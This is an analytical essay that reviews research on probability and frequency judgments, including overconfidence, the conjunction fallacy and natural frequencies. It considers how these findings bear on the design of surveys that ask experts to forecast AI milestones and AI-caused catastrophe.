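An estimated total also has an obvious weakness. Errors on single items can cancel out, so someone can get the total right while being wrong about nearly everything in it. Suppose that two experts forecast whether each of ten AI milestones will happen within a year, and four of them do:

| Milestone | Did it happen? | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
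| 1 | Yes | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| 5 | No | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 60% |
| 7 | No | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | No | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | No | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | No | 20% | 40% |
| **Expected number** | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.064 | 0.436 |

If a survey had asked only how many of the ten would happen, both experts would have correctly said four. But B's forecasts for the individual milestones are nearly the reverse of what happened. Someone who knew only that four in ten such milestones happen, and so said 40% every time, would have a Brier score of 0.24, much better than B's.

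The objection is weaker against the 1991 experiment than it may seem, because averaging confidence also lets errors cancel. The students' errors on the 50 general-knowledge answers had the same chance to cancel, so comparing the two averages was fair, and a 14-point gap remained between average confidence and accuracy. On the random city pairs, the errors in confidence did cancel. Average confidence was within a point of the truth, although only 90.8% of the answers that students called certain were right, and they did better than they expected on the answers they felt least sure about.

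Errors also cancelled out in the counts, but across people rather than across items. On the general-knowledge questions, 44 students underestimated their totals, 35 overestimated them, and one was exactly right. The high and low estimates offset each other, leaving an average error of about one answer. That is reassuring for a researcher who plans to average many experts' estimates, but less so for an official who asks only one expert.

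Even a perfect count of how many milestones will arrive doesn't identify which ones. Knowing that four of ten will arrive is useful for budgeting, but it gives a government worried about one particular milestone only a starting estimate of 40%.

### When the evidence stays the same

Konstanz students could draw on years of quizzes when they estimated their totals, so the experiment changed the evidence people used as well as the wording. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) kept the evidence fixed. They had 206 Stanford students rate their own personalities on three scales (extrovert or introvert, analytic or intuitive, adaptive or decisive). The students then answered 78 either-or questions about their habits, tastes and preferred jobs, such as whether they enjoyed gambling.

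Another 39 students saw only a personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and tried to predict the answers. Half predicted the answers of one person picked at random from those with that profile, and gave the probability that they were right. The other half predicted which answer most people with that profile had given, and estimated what percentage had given it. Both groups used the same scale, from 50% to 100%.

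The two groups gave nearly the same numbers. They differed significantly on 8 of the 78 items for one profile and 10 for the other, and chance alone would produce about 8 under the researchers' lenient test. Both groups were also badly overconfident, with average confidence of 72.1% and accuracy of 59.6%. In a repeat with 86 students in Israel, where the five most accurate won $20 each, average confidence was 76.9% and accuracy was 56.7%. For one profile, the people who estimated percentages put the average share of the predicted answer at 72% when it was 56%, and they guessed too high on 87% of the items.

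They went wrong because they relied on the personality profile. Their predictions closely followed how typical each answer seemed for that kind of person, which the researchers had measured separately. Other students, who saw no profile and estimated how many of their fellow students would give each answer, came closer to the real answers than those who saw one. The people who estimated percentages could have used the same general knowledge about students, but being asked for a percentage of a group did not prompt them to.

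This closely parallels the hypothetical-world question. One person with a given profile is like our world, and the group of people with that profile is like the set of worlds that resemble ours. In both cases, the description is the only information available. If asking about a group doesn't change what people think about, we have no reason to expect it to improve their calibration. The parallel is incomplete because both groups of participants gave percentages, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of writing down a whole number out of 1,000.

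Brenner and colleagues attribute the 1991 result to people using different evidence for the two kinds of question, and illustrate this with an example from earlier work by Griffin and Tversky. A sports commentator forecasts each match by comparing the two teams, and estimates how many of the season's forecasts will be right by remembering how hard forecasting is, so there's no reason for the answers to agree. But if the commentator has only the teams' strengths to consider for both questions, the answers will probably be the same.

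They also dispute the idea that random selection removes overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had more people, average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman collected some 25 sets of randomly chosen questions. People were well calibrated on average across these sets, but they were overconfident on all five where fewer than about 65% of answers were right and underconfident on all four where more than 78% were. Difficulty seems to matter more than how the researcher picks the questions, which suggests that people will tend to be overconfident in forecasts about AI, since most of those are hard.

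Price (1998) reports a result more favourable to frequencies in *Effects of a Relative-Frequency Elicitation Question on Likelihood Judgment Accuracy*. People were less overconfident when asked for a relative frequency than when asked for a probability. This is compatible with the Stanford result if the frequency wording sometimes prompts people to consider how often they are usually right. The Stanford students had no track record of guessing the habits of introverted, analytic, decisive strangers, so the wording could not prompt them to recall one.

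### Predicting one's own projects

Planning offers such reminders, since everyone has missed deadlines. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, though not how long other people's will. They imagine how the plan will unfold and pay little attention to relevant past experience. According to *Planning Fallacy*, an essay that summarizes work by Buehler and others, only 13% of students finished a project by the date they had given a 50% chance, and only 45% by the date they had called 99% certain.

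Psychologists call this way of thinking the inside view, and contrast it with the outside view. A talk titled *Making detailed predictions makes predictions worse* (Kelly and Simmons, 2014) reduces the inside view to the question "What will happen this time?" and the outside view to "What usually happens?" A frequency question seems to prompt people to take the outside view. If it did, it should make their plans more realistic.

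In *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, Griffin and Buehler (1999) tested this on students' real projects. Some students gave the probability that a particular project would be done on time, and others predicted how many of a set of projects would be. The two groups were about equally over-optimistic. When the same students answered both kinds of question, their predictions for the set were more cautious than for single projects, but still too optimistic. Results for general-knowledge questions were similar, and Griffin and Buehler concluded that frequency predictions differ from single-case predictions but are no better.

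A frequency question could fail to improve calibration if people still take the inside view of each case. A student asked how many of ten future projects will be on time can run through ten plans, find each of them convincing, and answer nine. Asking how many of the student's *last* ten projects were on time is different, because those projects already have a record, and only four may have been on time.

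### Real forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting tournaments are closer to what AI experts have to do than quiz questions and student projects are. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community paid teams of academics to forecast political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than its four rivals that the agency stopped funding the other four after the second year. The project moved its best 2% of forecasters into a separate group, the superforecasters, a label later used in the AI tournaments.

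Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. The questions were about single cases, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Forecasters divided 100% among the possible outcomes, and the researchers took the highest probability as the forecaster's confidence. Confidence averaged 65.4%, and the outcome rated most likely happened 63.3% of the time. At most levels of confidence, events also happened about as often as the forecasters said, so the averages were not close merely because errors cancelled out.

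The project had assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training or none:

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Single-case questions can therefore produce good calibration without a frequency format. The best group was overconfident by less than one point, which left little to correct. But the forecasters had advantages that experts on extinction lack. The average question was open for only 114 days, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they liked and received regular scores on their performance.

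The worst errors came from forecasts made with complete certainty. These made up 7.8% of forecasts and came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

### What the training taught

The training encouraged people to take the outside view by asking how often something like the event had happened in similar circumstances. This is a frequency question about real past cases, which forecasters answer before they give a single-case probability. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that the intelligence agencies might have used before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. About 26 of 194 countries (13%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of 18 in the Middle East (17%). Neither figure settles whether Iraq had them, but the agencies reported with high confidence that it did, and according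 to Chang and colleagues their assessments did not discuss any such rate.

Over four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores between 6% and 12% better than those of untrained ones. In the last year, for instance, the average score was 0.35 with training and 0.38 without. (These use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as the scores in the examples above.)

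It is much harder to say how much of this came from the comparison classes, because the training also covered averaging, statistical models, updating and common biases. In the first year, a different group received scenario training, which covered questioning assumptions and considering the best and worst cases, but not comparison classes. Their scores improved by 11%, against 10% for the group taught comparison classes. If both kinds of training work equally well, perhaps any hour spent thinking carefully about forecasting would help about as much.

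Data from the fourth year provide some evidence that comparison classes in particular help. Trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. They ticked comparison classes for 580 of 6,714 explanations, and those forecasts were the most accurate of any group. These forecasts averaged 0.17 on a scale that corrects for the difficulty of each question, where lower is better. Forecasts with no box ticked averaged 0.37, and those of the untrained group 0.49. But the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and they may have done so more often if they were careful people or if the past was a good guide to the question. Chang and colleagues also caution against concluding that the other principles did nothing.

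### The same words in a prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a frequency question on forecasts with known outcomes, but the forecasters were AI systems. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they gave four language models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events that would be settled in December of that year, after the models' training data ended. The standard prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. One of the 37 variations they tried added the question "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The model still had to give a percentage after answering it.

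This line gave the largest improvement of the 37. It lowered the average Brier score by 0.014, about 6% of the models' average of roughly 0.22. The gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models and corrected for the number of prompts. In a simpler test the gain was 0.019 and significant, but that test treated 370 forecasts on only 100 questions as independent. The best of 37 noisy results is also probably partly luck. When the researchers combined the line with other promising instructions and added two newer models, the gains were between 0.004 and 0.009, and none was significant.

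The averages suggest that the frequency question may have worked partly by lowering the models' forecasts. The forecasts averaged 45.3% with the standard prompt and 42.7% with the frequency question, the lowest average for any prompt. A prompt that asked for the historical frequency of similar events had the second-lowest average, 42.8%, and the second-largest gain. The two prompts that did the most harm had averages near the top, at 47% and 47.6%.

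Some of the gain may therefore come from simply lowering the forecasts. If a forecaster lowers every forecast by *d*, the average Brier score changes by

*d*² − 2*d* × (*f* − *h*),

where *f* is the original average forecast and *h* is the share of events that happened. Here *d* is 0.026 and *f* is 0.453. If about 17% of the events happened, the shift alone would account for the whole gain. If a third of them did, it would account for about 40% of it.

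A lower average forecast can still reflect better thinking. For example, one question was whether X, the social media company, would declare bankruptcy in 2024. A comparison class helps forecasters notice that most large companies don't go bankrupt in any given year. But a forecaster who has learned only to give lower numbers would do worse on questions where surprising things do happen.

### Which of this could apply to AI forecasts?

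The result about comparison classes is the most promising for AI experts, because many near-term questions about AI have past cases. Someone forecasting whether a company will release a model on schedule can look up how often it has done so before. For such questions, it seems sensible to have experts count the past cases before they give a probability, though nobody has shown how much of the gain from training came from this step.

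The past record can also mislead if progress speeds up. The XPT's specialists thought AI was unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by July 2025, but it did. If they had first asked how often AI had met such ambitious targets on time before 2022, they might well have given it an even lower chance. The past is usually a better guide to political events than to AI progress.

Researchers could also ask AI experts to estimate how many of their own forecasts will be right, as the Konstanz students did with their quiz answers. Suppose an expert makes 20 forecasts about the coming year with an average confidence of 80%, and then expects 13 of them to be right. That is 65%, so the expert suspects some overconfidence but doesn't know which forecasts are overconfident. Scaling all 20 down could make them worse. On the random city pairs, the students' confidence was right and their estimated totals were wrong,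 so the same adjustment would have made their confidence less accurate. The students also had years of quizzes to judge by, whereas few AI experts have had their forecasts scored, so most have little experience from which to estimate their success rate.

The Stanford experiment is the best guide to the hypothetical-world question. Imagining worlds gives experts no new evidence, so they will most likely give the same number with the same errors. Considering how often predictions of catastrophe have come true would give them new evidence, but the question doesn't prompt them to do that.

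None of these studies provides much evidence about very small probabilities. The intelligence agency chose tournament questions about outcomes it thought had a 10% to 90% chance, because it considered the rest too easy. Many forecasts of human extinction from AI are well below 10%. The closest evidence comes from forecasters who felt certain. About one in six of the events they ruled out happened. Reasonable people disagreed about most of those questions, so the failure rate would surely be lower for truly remote events. But a forecaster who gives extinction a 0% chance is making the kind of claim on which the tournament's forecasters were most overconfident, and a question about 100 worlds makes it easy to answer 0.

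## Do frequency questions make judgments more coherent?

Imagining 1,000 worlds might help an expert keep several answers consistent, even though it provides no new information about AI, because people can check their answers for consistency without new evidence. For example, a LEAP panelist who thinks a catastrophe caused by AI is more probable than a catastrophe from any cause could notice the mistake without learning anything more about either.

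The best-studied mistake of this kind is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in the early 1980s with an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. When asked to rank statements about Linda by probability, 80% to 90% of people put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Adding "feminist" improves the resemblance but makes the group smaller.

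Professional forecasters make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others gave the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, so they rated the two events together as more than three times as probable as the suspension alone, although the combination can't be more probable. Scenarios about AI probably have the same effect. A scenario in which somebody steals a model, uses it to design a virus and releases the virus can seem more probable than "AI contributes to a pandemic",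 although it is only one way that could happen.

### Percentages, counts and a third question

Tversky and Kahneman also found the first evidence that asking for counts reduces errors. They described a health survey of men in British Columbia to students and asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher percentage. Other students read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many belonged to each group. Only 25% of them made the same error. Both versions were about a group of men, so the improvement must have come from the response scale or from stating the size of the group, not from switching between one case and many.

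Another change worked nearly as well. Tversky and Kahneman had some students also estimate how many of the men were over 55, before they estimated the combined group:

| Students who made the error | Without the question about age | With the question about age |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

The extra question halved the errors even when everybody answered in percentages. Training also mattered, as only 28% of 62 advanced students who had taken a statistics course made the error in the percentage version. Most AI researchers have studied statistics, so their answers would probably contain fewer errors for a change of format to remove than the other students' answers did.

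Later results varied widely. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) compares several of them. Klaus Fiedler (1988) gave people seven problems, including Linda's, and asked some of them how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted each statement. The error rate fell from 73% to 23%, and in a second experiment with five problems, from 70% to 25%. But Jones, Jones and Frisch (1995) found almost no difference, with error rates of 85% for single cases and 81% for frequencies.

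Hertwig and Gigerenzer blame the word "probability" for most of the errors. In everyday language "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and it is plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller. They had 18 students in Munich rank the statements about Linda and then explain the word to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen of the 18 made the error. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common one was "possibility". Another 20 students estimated frequencies and then explained "frequency". All but one of their 55 explanations were about numbers, and none of these students made the error. The ambiguity of "probability" accounts for some of the students' errors, but it should matter less for AI researchers, who use the word in its mathematical sense at work.

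To find out which part of the frequency version did the work, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 98 students in Salzburg four versions of the Linda problem:

| What the students read | What they estimated | Students who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 women share Linda's features | How many of the 200 are bank tellers, and so on | 13% |
| A description of Linda, then "Imagine 200 women" who fit it | How many of the 200 | 20% |
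| A description of Linda, then "Imagine women" who fit it | How many, out of a total that the student chose | 16% |
| 200 women share Linda's features, and chance picks Linda from among them | The probability that Linda is a bank teller, and so on | 67% |

The second version is very close to a hypothetical-world question. It describes one individual and then has people imagine many others like her, just as an expert starts from our world and imagines 999 more. Only 5 of 25 students made the error, so imaginary cases can apparently reduce this error, as real ones do.

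The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. In other experiments that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, people made about 30 percentage points fewer errors when they estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. Surveys of AI experts ask for estimates, so the right baseline for them is something like the 67% in the last row, not the 80% to 90% in the original ranking task. The gap between that baseline and the frequency version is still more than 45 points, in groups of about 25 people.

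In all four versions, though, each student judged both "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" on the same occasion, so anyone who wrote 20 women for the first and 40 for the second could see both numbers.

### A joint experiment by two opponents

In a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that people still judge by resemblance when they estimate frequencies, and that counting helps them catch the error only when they see both categories together. They gave a frequency version of the Linda problem to three groups of students. Most of the students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" obeyed the rule that the second number can't be larger than the first. When separate groups estimated each number, the average was significantly higher for "bank tellers and active feminists."

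Ralph Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous. Somebody who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everybody in either group, which would be more people than the bank tellers alone. Hertwig tested this in Munich with 30 students per group, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. Their average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the version with "and", 30% asked, without prompting, which meaning was intended.

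Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter through what they called an adversarial collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). The two sides agreed on the design and stated their predictions, and Mellers collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and no participant saw both the broad group and the narrow one.

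Hertwig predicted that any phrase that ruled out the "either" reading would eliminate the error, and proposed "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman predicted that the error would persist with this phrase and with "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and". Both expected "bank tellers who are feminists" to eliminate the error, because "who are" clearly restricts the group.

In the first experiment, with about 108 Ohio State students per group, each student also estimated the number of high school teachers, as a filler question. Each side then designed one more experiment. Hertwig removed the filler question. Kahneman put in five, such as "insurance people", and had students rank all the groups by size before estimating. An asterisk marks averages significantly above the one for bank tellers:

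| Average number out of 100 women like Linda | One filler question | No filler question | Five filler questions and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | – |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3* | – | – |

Hertwig's prediction failed in the first and third experiments but succeeded in the second, a result that completely surprised Kahneman. Both men were wrong about the effect of the phrase "who are" in the first experiment. A parallel problem described James, a rebellious dropout who might be an artist, a Republican or both. It produced no error with any phrase in the first experiment, but its results matched the pattern for Linda in the other two.

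Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that filler questions make people compare groups and that comparing makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that comparison encourages people to picture a typical member of each group and judge by resemblance, while a single question leaves them free to read it carefully and notice that "and are" narrows the group. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mainly changed the estimate for the broader group, bank tellers, which fell from 21.4 to 14.3. The estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" stayed about the same, at 21.8 and 22.8. A researcher could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing suitable fillers. Hertwig also doubted that comparing separate groups of participants can show inconsistency, since no individual participant has contradicted themselves.

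Hertwig eventually accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people do not judge by resemblance. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with a preregistered plan. They found the error again with Linda but not with James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes the error.

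Hertwig's last objection has some force in psychology but less in a survey. If one group of experts gives 5% to an AI catastrophe and another gives 8% to an AI catastrophe that begins with a cyberattack, a policymaker who reads both estimates has to deal with the contradiction, even if no single expert holds both views. Survey designers often show each respondent only some of the questions to save time, and frequencies did worst under that condition.

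### Nested groups, or a mind made for counting?

Researchers have long disagreed about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) offer an evolutionary explanation. People make fewer errors with frequencies, including overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy, so they may be "good intuitive statisticians after all" when information comes in a form that human minds evolved to use. Our ancestors could count how many hunts had succeeded, but they did not receive information such as "this hunt has a 30% chance of success."

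The rival explanation, which psychologists call the nested-sets explanation, is that counts let people see that one group lies inside another. Someone who thinks of 100 men can picture those who have had heart attacks, then those among them who are over 55, and see that the second group can't be bigger. If this explanation is right, anything else that reveals the nesting should also help, and a frequency question that hides the nesting should not.

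The evidence mostly favours the nested-sets explanation. In the health survey, the question about age reduced errors without any counts. In Mellers's experiments, everybody answered in counts, and the errors came back when each person saw only one of the groups. Sloman, Over and colleagues (*Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, 2003) tested the explanations directly. When they separated the two critical statements of a conjunction problem, making it harder to see that one group lay inside the other, the frequency version lost its advantage.

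Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own data on word counts fit the same account. They asked how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel have seven letters and end in "-ing", and how many have seven letters with "n" as the sixth. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. People who judged only one kind gave average estimates of 425 for "-ing" and 212 for the sixth-letter "n", because "-ing" words come to mind easily. People who judged both gave averages of 282 and 457, and only 8 of 31 contradicted themselves. The error in the separate judgments occurred even though people were counting ordinary objects, which a mind made for counting should do well.

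The strongest evidence that mentioning a group doesn't help comes from the fourth version of the Linda problem in Salzburg. It mentioned 200 women who shared Linda's features, and 67% of students still made the conjunction error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that the word "frequency" matters and the visible group does not. But the students had to give the probability that one woman, Linda, was a bank teller, which they could do without thinking about the other 199. Mentioning a group may not help unless people have to divide it up to answer.

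If frequency questions helped because the mind is adapted to counting, AI surveys could replace "What is the probability?" with "In how many of 1,000 worlds?" If they help because they show how outcomes nest within one another, asking about 1,000 worlds on one page and another 1,000 ten pages later would make answers little more coherent. A survey that keeps percentages but puts related outcomes side by side may then do nearly as well as one that asks for frequencies in the same layout.

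### Combining numbers that somebody else supplies

Frequencies are best known for helping with a different kind of problem. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A test always detects it, but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease? Most people, including many physicians, answer 95%.

With probabilities, the solution uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

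0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Stating the same problem in counts makes Bayes' theorem unnecessary. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, and one of them, or about 2%, is ill.

Counts obtained by following one group through in this way are called natural frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) with showing that natural frequencies reduce the number of mental steps. The figure of 50 already accounts for the size of the healthy majority, so nobody has to remember to multiply by 0.999. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 articles on such problems and put the average success rate at about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. That is a large improvement, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Sloman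 and colleagues also reduced the usual error in other ways, by stating the probabilities more clearly and by drawing a diagram of the groups.

The rise from 4% to 24% is not good evidence for using frequency questions about AI, because the task is different. Everyone who solves the medical problem receives the same three numbers, and there is one correct way to combine them. The frequency format only makes the arithmetic easier. An expert who forecasts whether AI will cause a catastrophe receives no numbers. The hard part is deciding whether the first figure should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and counting people or worlds doesn't help with that.

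Natural frequencies could help with the later step of combining estimates. Suppose an expert has already decided that 300 of 1,000 worlds build AI that could escape human control, that it does escape in 60 of those, and that 6 of those 60 end in extinction. The expert can read off 0.6% without multiplying 30%, 20% and 10%. The answer is also sure to be coherent, because each group is part of the one before. If the 300 should have been 30, however, the result is still coherent but ten times too high.

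### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Breaking an outcome into parts can itself make estimates contradict each other. When some people estimate the probability of each of several mutually exclusive outcomes and others estimate the probability that any of them happens, the separate estimates usually add up to more than the overall estimate. The excess grows with the number of parts. In their support theory, Tversky and Koehler (1994) attributed this to "unpacking", in which mentioning a component draws attention to it, so people give it more weight than when a general description includes it without naming it. An exception is an event and its opposite, such as rain and no rain, for which the two estimates add up to about 100% on average.

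Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, think that random error can explain both patterns without any difference in attention. They suppose that people judge how often it is windy by checking remembered days, and that they misread each memory with some small probability *d*. If the true share of windy days is *P*, the average estimate will be

*P* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*) × *d* = *P* + *d* − 2*dP*

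This pushes small probabilities up and large ones down. If *d* is 2%, an event that happened in 1% of remembered cases gets an average estimate of about 3%. If that event is split into five parts, each part's estimate has its own error, so the five estimates add up to about 11%, while the estimate of the whole remains at 3%. With *n* parts, the sum exceeds the estimate of the whole by (*n* − 1) × *d*. For an event and its opposite, the upward and downward errors cancel, so the average estimates add up to exactly 100%.

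Costello and Watts tested the model on Irish weather. In one experiment, 35 students gave the probability of some kind of weather, such as "cold and windy", on a randomly selected day. Another 33 imagined 100 days chosen at random and said on how many of them the weather would be like that. All the answers were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the questions appeared in random order. After excluding two people who gave nearly the same answer to everything, Costello and Watts analysed both groups together:

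| | Average excess of the parts over the whole (points out of 100) | Excess in the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold and windy" plus "cold and not windy", against "cold" | about 26 | *d* |
| "Cold and windy", "cold and not windy" and "windy and not cold", against "cold or windy" | about 49 | 2*d* |

The second excess is nearly twice the first, as the model predicts, with *d* at about 25%. (The rows use one pair of words as an example, but the averages cover nine pairs.) Costello and Watts don't give separate totals for the people who counted days, who made up about half the sample. If those people's answers had been consistent, the others would have needed an average excess of nearly 100 points. So evidently, even when people counted days, their estimates for the parts added up to more than their estimates for the whole.

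Asking for frequencies didn't prevent the conjunction fallacy either. Participants rated the combination above one of its parts in 46% of cases. In an earlier experiment with 42 people giving probabilities and 41 counting days, the rate was 49%, and Costello and Watts report "little difference" between the two kinds of question. The nested-sets explanation can account for the apparent conflict with Fiedler's large effects. The probability question already mentioned a randomly selected day, so both groups had a set of days to think about. The questions also came separately and in random order, as they do in many surveys, so "cold" might have appeared long before "cold and windy", and neither group could easily see that every cold and windy day is also a cold day.

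In the noise model, experts can give contradictory answers even when they understand that one event includes the other. If an expert thinks that nearly every global catastrophe in the next five years would come from AI, the probabilities for "any cause" and "AI" should be almost equal, say 10% and 9%. A little random error can then put them in the wrong order, up to half the time in the model. Some of the inconsistency in expert surveys may arise this way. Asking twice and averaging wouldn't necessarily reduce it. When Nilsson and colleagues (2009) had people judge the same probabilities twice, the averages broke the rule more often than the single answers did. Costello and Watts got the same result when they simulated that experiment with their model, with errors in 19% of averages and 16% of single answers. They explain that people round their answers, so single answers for the two events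 often come out equal, which doesn't count as an error. Averages come out equal less often.

Random error can't be the whole explanation, however. In the model, random error can reverse the order of one person's two estimates, but not the order of the averages over many people. The narrower group should therefore never have a reliably higher average, but "feminist bank tellers" averaged 32 and "bank tellers" 25. The model also can't apply literally to very rare events, because with *d* at 25%, people would give an average of at least 25% to something that has never happened.

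Costello and Watts also test their model with a check whose results fit it less well than they suggest. They add each person's estimates for "cold" and "windy", and subtract those for "cold and windy" and "cold or windy". Probability theory requires the result to be zero, and the model predicts zero on average. The average was 0.7 in the first experiment. In the second it was −3.9, and a similar combination gave 3.8. Costello and Watts average these last two figures to −0.01 and count this as close agreement, but the result is near zero only because the two errors have opposite signs. Even so, averages within 4 points of zero are impressive for people who made the conjunction fallacy almost half the time.

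### What nested AI outcomes would need

Forecasts about AI are full of outcomes inside other outcomes. Extinction caused by AI lies inside catastrophe caused by AI, which lies inside catastrophe from any cause, and the same holds for dates, since extinction by 2050 lies inside extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave answers that look like a conjunction error when they expected AI to do every task decades before it could do every job. A hypothetical-world question would have to show the expert that such outcomes share one set of worlds:

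1. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. In how many does a catastrophe kill more than 10% of people within five years?
2. In how many of those worlds is AI the cause?
3. In how many of the worlds you counted in question 2 does nobody survive?

The words "of those worlds" matter because they show that the second question is about a subset of the first. If the second question began with a fresh set of 1,000 worlds, it would hide the nesting, like the frequency questions that failed in the Linda problem. The broad outcome therefore has to come first and stay on the screen. Experts could also answer in percentages ("If there is such a catastrophe, what is the probability that AI is the cause?"). If the nested-sets explanation is right, that should work about as well for people who are comfortable with conditional probabilities.

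The set of worlds also has to be large enough for rare outcomes. An expert who assigns 10 of 1,000 worlds to any catastrophe and 6 to AI catastrophe has only a few whole numbers left to choose from for extinction, so 100,000 worlds would be better.

A question that lists causes of catastrophe needs an "any other cause" option. In Mellers's first experiment, about two-thirds of the students made their two answers add up to 100, although nobody had told them to and the groups they were counting, such as bank tellers and high school teachers, don't include everybody. Experts who see only "AI" and "nuclear war" may likewise divide all catastrophes between the two, and so attribute to AI some that pandemics would cause.

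Forcing answers to be consistent can also hide a contradiction without improving the forecast. Suppose an expert, asked on separate pages, would give 10% to a catastrophe from any cause and 20% to one caused by AI. On the nested form, the expert first writes 100 of 1,000 worlds for any cause, and then can't write more than 100 for AI, so both answers become 10%. If an AI catastrophe happens, the squared errors on the two questions add up to 1.62, compared with 1.45 for the contradictory pair. Changing both answers to 15% would have given a lower total error than the contradictory pair whatever happened. The form should therefore let experts go back and change the first number, since that may be the one they got wrong.

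## Does the format change how far apart the answers lie?

Experts whose answers follow the rules of probability can still disagree widely. Whether a new question format brings their answers closer together depends partly on how the researcher measures the distance, for example as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose two experts give one event chances of 1% and 10%, and two others give a different event chances of 41% and 50%. Both gaps are 9 percentage points, but the higher estimate is ten times the lower one in the first pair and only about 1.2 times the lower one in the second.

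Log-odds capture the difference. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds head towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0.

| Two experts' answers | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
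| 41% and 50% | 9 | 0.36 |
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |

The bottom row matters most for question formats. Suppose a frequency question divided every expert's answer by ten, so that 1% and 10% became 0.1% and 1%. The gap would shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but the higher answer would still be ten times the lower one. Any format that lowers small probabilities will therefore seem to bring experts closer to agreement if the researcher measures spread in percentage points.

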